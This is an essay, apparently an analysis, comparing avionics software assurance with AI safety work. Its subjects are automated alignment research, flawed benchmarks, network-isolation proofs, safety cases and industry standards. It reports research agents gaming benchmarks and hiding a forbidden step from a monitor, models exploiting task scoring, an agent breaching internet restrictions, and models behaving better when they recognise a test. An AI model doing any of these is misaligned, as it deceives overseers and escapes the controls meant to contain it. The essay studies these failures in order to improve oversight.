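A model that improves from 60% to 80% has closed half the gap to 100%. Chen and colleagues calculate this fraction for each of three to five benchmarks and combine the results with a geometric mean, which is zero if the model has not improved on even one of them. Results of 0.6, 0.6 and 0 give zero, whereas an ordinary average would give 0.4. This stops an agent from concentrating on the easiest test. The researchers also disqualify methods that clearly damage the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

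For all ten failures, the leading method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods selected for further testing worked on models up to 4.7 times larger and beat the untrained model in nearly all the Petri audits. When agents optimised only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over to others.

#### The comparison with people

Twenty-eight researchers with at least a year's experience in AI safety proposed 30 methods for seven of the failures and had up to eight hours for each. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average.

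The comparison favours the agents because they could try about 150 methods for each failure and see the score every time, while the people had one attempt and no feedback. For three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and passed the capability checks. Chen and colleagues accept that this is not a direct comparison, and point out that the best of 150 noisy scores will be too high. If 150 methods were equally good and each score had a random error of 3 percentage points, the best would appear about 8 points better than it was.

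The cost difference is more convincing. An agent costs about $4 an hour in language model fees, while the human researchers received $150 an hour. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight hours. The $960 excludes the graphics processors, which would run for about 75 hours on training alone for 150 methods. It also excludes the work people did to build and validate the benchmarks.

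#### Who checks the checkers

In DO-330's terms, the automated researcher resembles an unqualified code generator. The benchmarks and audits check its output, as Code Inspector checks code generated from Simulink models, so they would need to be qualified rather than the researcher.

But a benchmark, unlike a sound checker, can give a bad method a good score, and an agent that tries 150 methods has 150 chances to find such a weakness. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In 26 of them, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance; one agent called this "just a lottery on a fixed-quality model". In others, the agent built training data that imitated the benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden step from the monitor. None of the 39 became a reported method. The 2.4% excludes any cheating the monitors missed.

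The same language model, Claude Opus 4.8, also proposed the methods, approved the code and confirmed the suspected cheating. The two code generators in Pothon's example were developed separately so that they would be unlikely to share a fault, but two copies of the same model have all the same faults. If the model tends to miss some form of deception, it could propose a method with that weakness and then approve it.

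In a last experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 produced training data for an early version of the stronger Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the best result scored 65% in the Petri audit, using only about 2,400 training examples. The version that Anthropic released scored 72%. The 65% is weaker evidence than the earlier results because the agent was now optimising for Petri, which had been an independent test in the main experiments.

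Chen and colleagues limit their claim to failures that somebody can already measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) deals with failures that nobody can measure yet. It argues that much safety research consists of vague tasks whose results people can't reliably judge. Automated research on such tasks could contain systematic errors that neither people nor agents notice, even if no agent is trying to deceive anyone. A company relying on that research would then be confident in an unsafe model. Avionics engineers face a similar danger with code generators, but they can check the generated code against a requirement.

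### When the checker is wrong

Even tests with an apparently clear right answer can be faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects, each with tests used to judge whether a model's solution is correct. OpenAI had software developers screen the whole set in 2024.

In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 of the problems, chosen because models often failed them. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on* that at least 82 of these (59.4%), or about 16% of the full set, had tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. In another audit that year, it found faulty checks in SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of similar problems.

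SWE-bench Verified can underestimate a model because some tests reject correct work, or overestimate it because the model has already seen some of the problems. In avionics, a test that rejects correct code is a nuisance, because an engineer investigates and finds nothing wrong. But if a company uses the benchmark score to decide whether a model is capable enough to need stricter safeguards, rejecting correct work is dangerous, because it may leave a powerful model without those safeguards.

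Screening by people did not prevent any of this. A second look at the problems that models kept failing exposed the bad tests. This is close to the structural coverage rule, which requires engineers to explain every gap in coverage. Following such a rule takes time, and a company has little reason to spend it on problems that models pass, even though overly lenient tests would be found there.

A result can also depend on what counts as success. METR, an organisation that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete, published a range for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 because the estimate depended on how it scored runs in which the model had cheated. Suppose a model attempts 100 tasks, solves 40 without cheating, passes 20 by exploiting the scoring and fails the other 40. Its success rate is 60% if cheating counts as success, 40% if it counts as failure and 50% if the 20 runs are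 excluded. Improving the tool that runs the tests would not settle which figure is right, because someone has to decide what the test is for. An aviation standard would have specified that in advance.

### Proving the parts around the model

Some parts of an AI system do have exact requirements. A company that trains a model in an isolated cluster of computers can require that no program in the cluster reaches the internet. Network rules are finite and have an exact meaning, so a solver can check the requirement for every possible message, much as Amazon's tool checks who can reach a customer's data. The proof doesn't depend on the model's goals or capabilities, and the company can repeat it automatically whenever someone changes a rule.

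Like other formal proofs, a proof that a model can't send messages out of a network depends on its assumptions. If the engineers leave the service that looks up internet addresses out of their description of the network, the proof will succeed even if a model can send messages through that service. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes a report that an OpenAI agent got through a gap in the company's internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a complementary check, in which teams of the company's strongest models continually try to reach the live internet from inside the network. These attacks can find a route that the engineers forgot to describe, but they can't show that no others remain.

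#### Guaranteed safe AI

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes a more ambitious proposal, which would extend proof to the AI system's effects on the world. It calls for three components: a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings; a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable; and a verifier, which produces a proof that anyone can check. The proof may establish a limit on the probability of harm where certainty is impossible.

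For a drone, the specification might be that it never comes within 100 metres of another aircraft. The world model would describe how aircraft move and how large the sensor errors can be. The verifier would prove that the controller keeps the drone at least that far away in every case the world model allows. This is appealing because nobody needs to understand the controller, which could be any kind of neural network, as long as the proof about its actions holds.

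In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, Andrew Dickson (2024) objects that a proof is about symbols, but the safety of a real system depends on how well those symbols match the world. For example, nobody has a model of the human body complete and accurate enough to prove that a new molecule will do no harm. Measuring the starting conditions of such a system precisely enough would also be hard. Defenders of formal verification can reply that a model needn't be exact if it errs on the safe side. For instance, a drone's world model can allow for other aircraft turning as sharply as physics permits.

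The avionics record supports both sides. Proof has worked well for narrow requirements, such as those for Airbus's C functions, but it doesn't catch mistakes in the requirements. In this proposal, the specification and the world model are both requirements of a sort. A language model that answers questions about medicine, law and programming would need a specification and a world model that cover everything its users might do with the answers. The idea is much more realistic for a drone, a chemical plant or a network boundary, and most of the engineers who know how to do it work in industries that already use formal methods.

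### Safety cases for training runs

When nobody can list every requirement for a system, a company can argue for its safety in a less prescribed form. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The method comes from older safety-critical industries. Under DO-178C, applicants produce evidence that they have met set objectives, but the writer of a safety case must also construct the argument.

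On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. OpenAI would like the documentation to reach the standard of a safety case, but calls that an "aspirational north star" and accepts that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new and complex behaviour emerges as models become more capable.

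The technical part covers how the company trains the model to behave, how it contains the model and how it monitors it. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* lists some of the measures:

- Agents and people both review the training data.
- Developers track whether models recognise that they are being tested, and set limits that block further progress.
- Records of what agents did go into storage that nobody can alter.
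- Automated graders do not see the model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training doesn't teach it to hide its thoughts.

The guidelines cover only training by reinforcement learning, and not what happens when employees or customers use the model.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, by Bu Shuqing of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, describes the management controls. Someone who did not write the safety case looks for flaws in it and writes a dissenting report, which the training team must answer. The head of research (or a vice-president), the head of safety and the chief scientist then review the case, and any one of them can stop the run. If nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time, the run pauses automatically. Auditors get enough access to check whether the safety case's argument holds.

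Much of this resembles DO-178C's rules on independent checking. The large difference is that in aviation an outside authority accepts or rejects the evidence, while here the three people with a veto work for the company that wants to train the model.

Mowshowitz welcomed the proposal as far ahead of current practice if OpenAI fully carried it out, but doubted that it would be enough for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about safety arguments that work through a list of known risks, since the danger may come from one that isn't on it. He would also count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. By November 2026, OpenAI reported that it had introduced safety cases and that its new requirements slowed model releases. Delay is part of the burden of this kind of assurance, and tools can shorten only some of it. They can collect records and rerun tests, but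 people have to write the safety argument, challenge it and make the decision.

### Would companies build and share the tools?

DO-178C's fixed objectives created customers for tools and for kits of qualification evidence, which is the strongest reason to expect the avionics pattern to repeat with AI. An AI equivalent might be a kit for a monitoring tool, containing a few thousand planted incidents, the correct verdict on each, and the results for every version of the tool. There are only a few frontier developers, but a few customers can be enough to spread the cost of a kit. Some sharing already happens, since Petri is open source and Chen and colleagues have published their code and benchmarks.

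OpenAI has made a similar argument. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* quotes the company's view that international standards can create "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". No such definitions currently bind the whole industry. In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI complains that it makes consequential safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories work to comparable standards. An AI company that spends more on assurance than its competitors may fall behind, a risk aircraft manufacturers don't face when they all answer to the same authority.

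OpenAI suggests starting with thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. To pass the first threshold, a developer would have to show that people can still monitor the model effectively. This would give the industry something like assurance levels and a first objective. But aviation sets its levels by how much harm a failure could do, while perplexity measures ability. A model that controls a company's servers could do far more harm if it failed than an identical model that can only answer questions, even though both have the same perplexity.

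#### Models that change every few weeks

Automation normally saves more when releases are frequent, and OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra within weeks of GPT-6 Astra, far faster than any avionics product. But the saving depends on the tool's evidence remaining valid from one model to the next. DO-330 requires an unchanged environment for that, and the most important part of a monitor's environment is the model it watches. A monitor that catches nearly every planted incident in a model that writes down its intentions may miss most of them in a successor that doesn't. If each new model requires new trials that people must design and check, the cost of qualification recurs with every release.

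Automated researchers could help by generating new trials as quickly as developers produce new models. But they would need a reference for judging which verdicts are correct, and Chen and colleagues leave building benchmarks to people.

#### Models that recognise a test

Flight-control software behaves the same on a test bench as in the air, given the same inputs. A language model may detect that it is being tested and behave better. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of real tasks but recognises nine tests out of ten and always behaves well in those. The tests will show a rate of 0.1%, and running more of them will make the company more confident in that figure without correcting it.

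Developers have some defences against models recognising tests. OpenAI's guidelines treat this recognition as something to measure and limit, and in their work on larger models, Chen and colleagues reject any training method that increases it. Both defences depend on detecting the recognition, which is easier when a model mentions it in its reasoning. Developers can also monitor the model in real use, where there is no test to recognise, which makes monitoring more valuable for AI than for avionics. Monitoring finds the problem only after the model has started to do harm, so it suits mistakes that a company can stop or reverse.

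Despite these difficulties, developers could agree on a first set of objectives for the parts they can specify or measure, such as network isolation, tamper-proof records and the rate at which monitors catch planted incidents. Mowshowitz reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to form a standards body by early 2027. Its members would be writing rules for themselves, and they would have no earlier versions to revise, whereas DO-178C followed thirty years of them.
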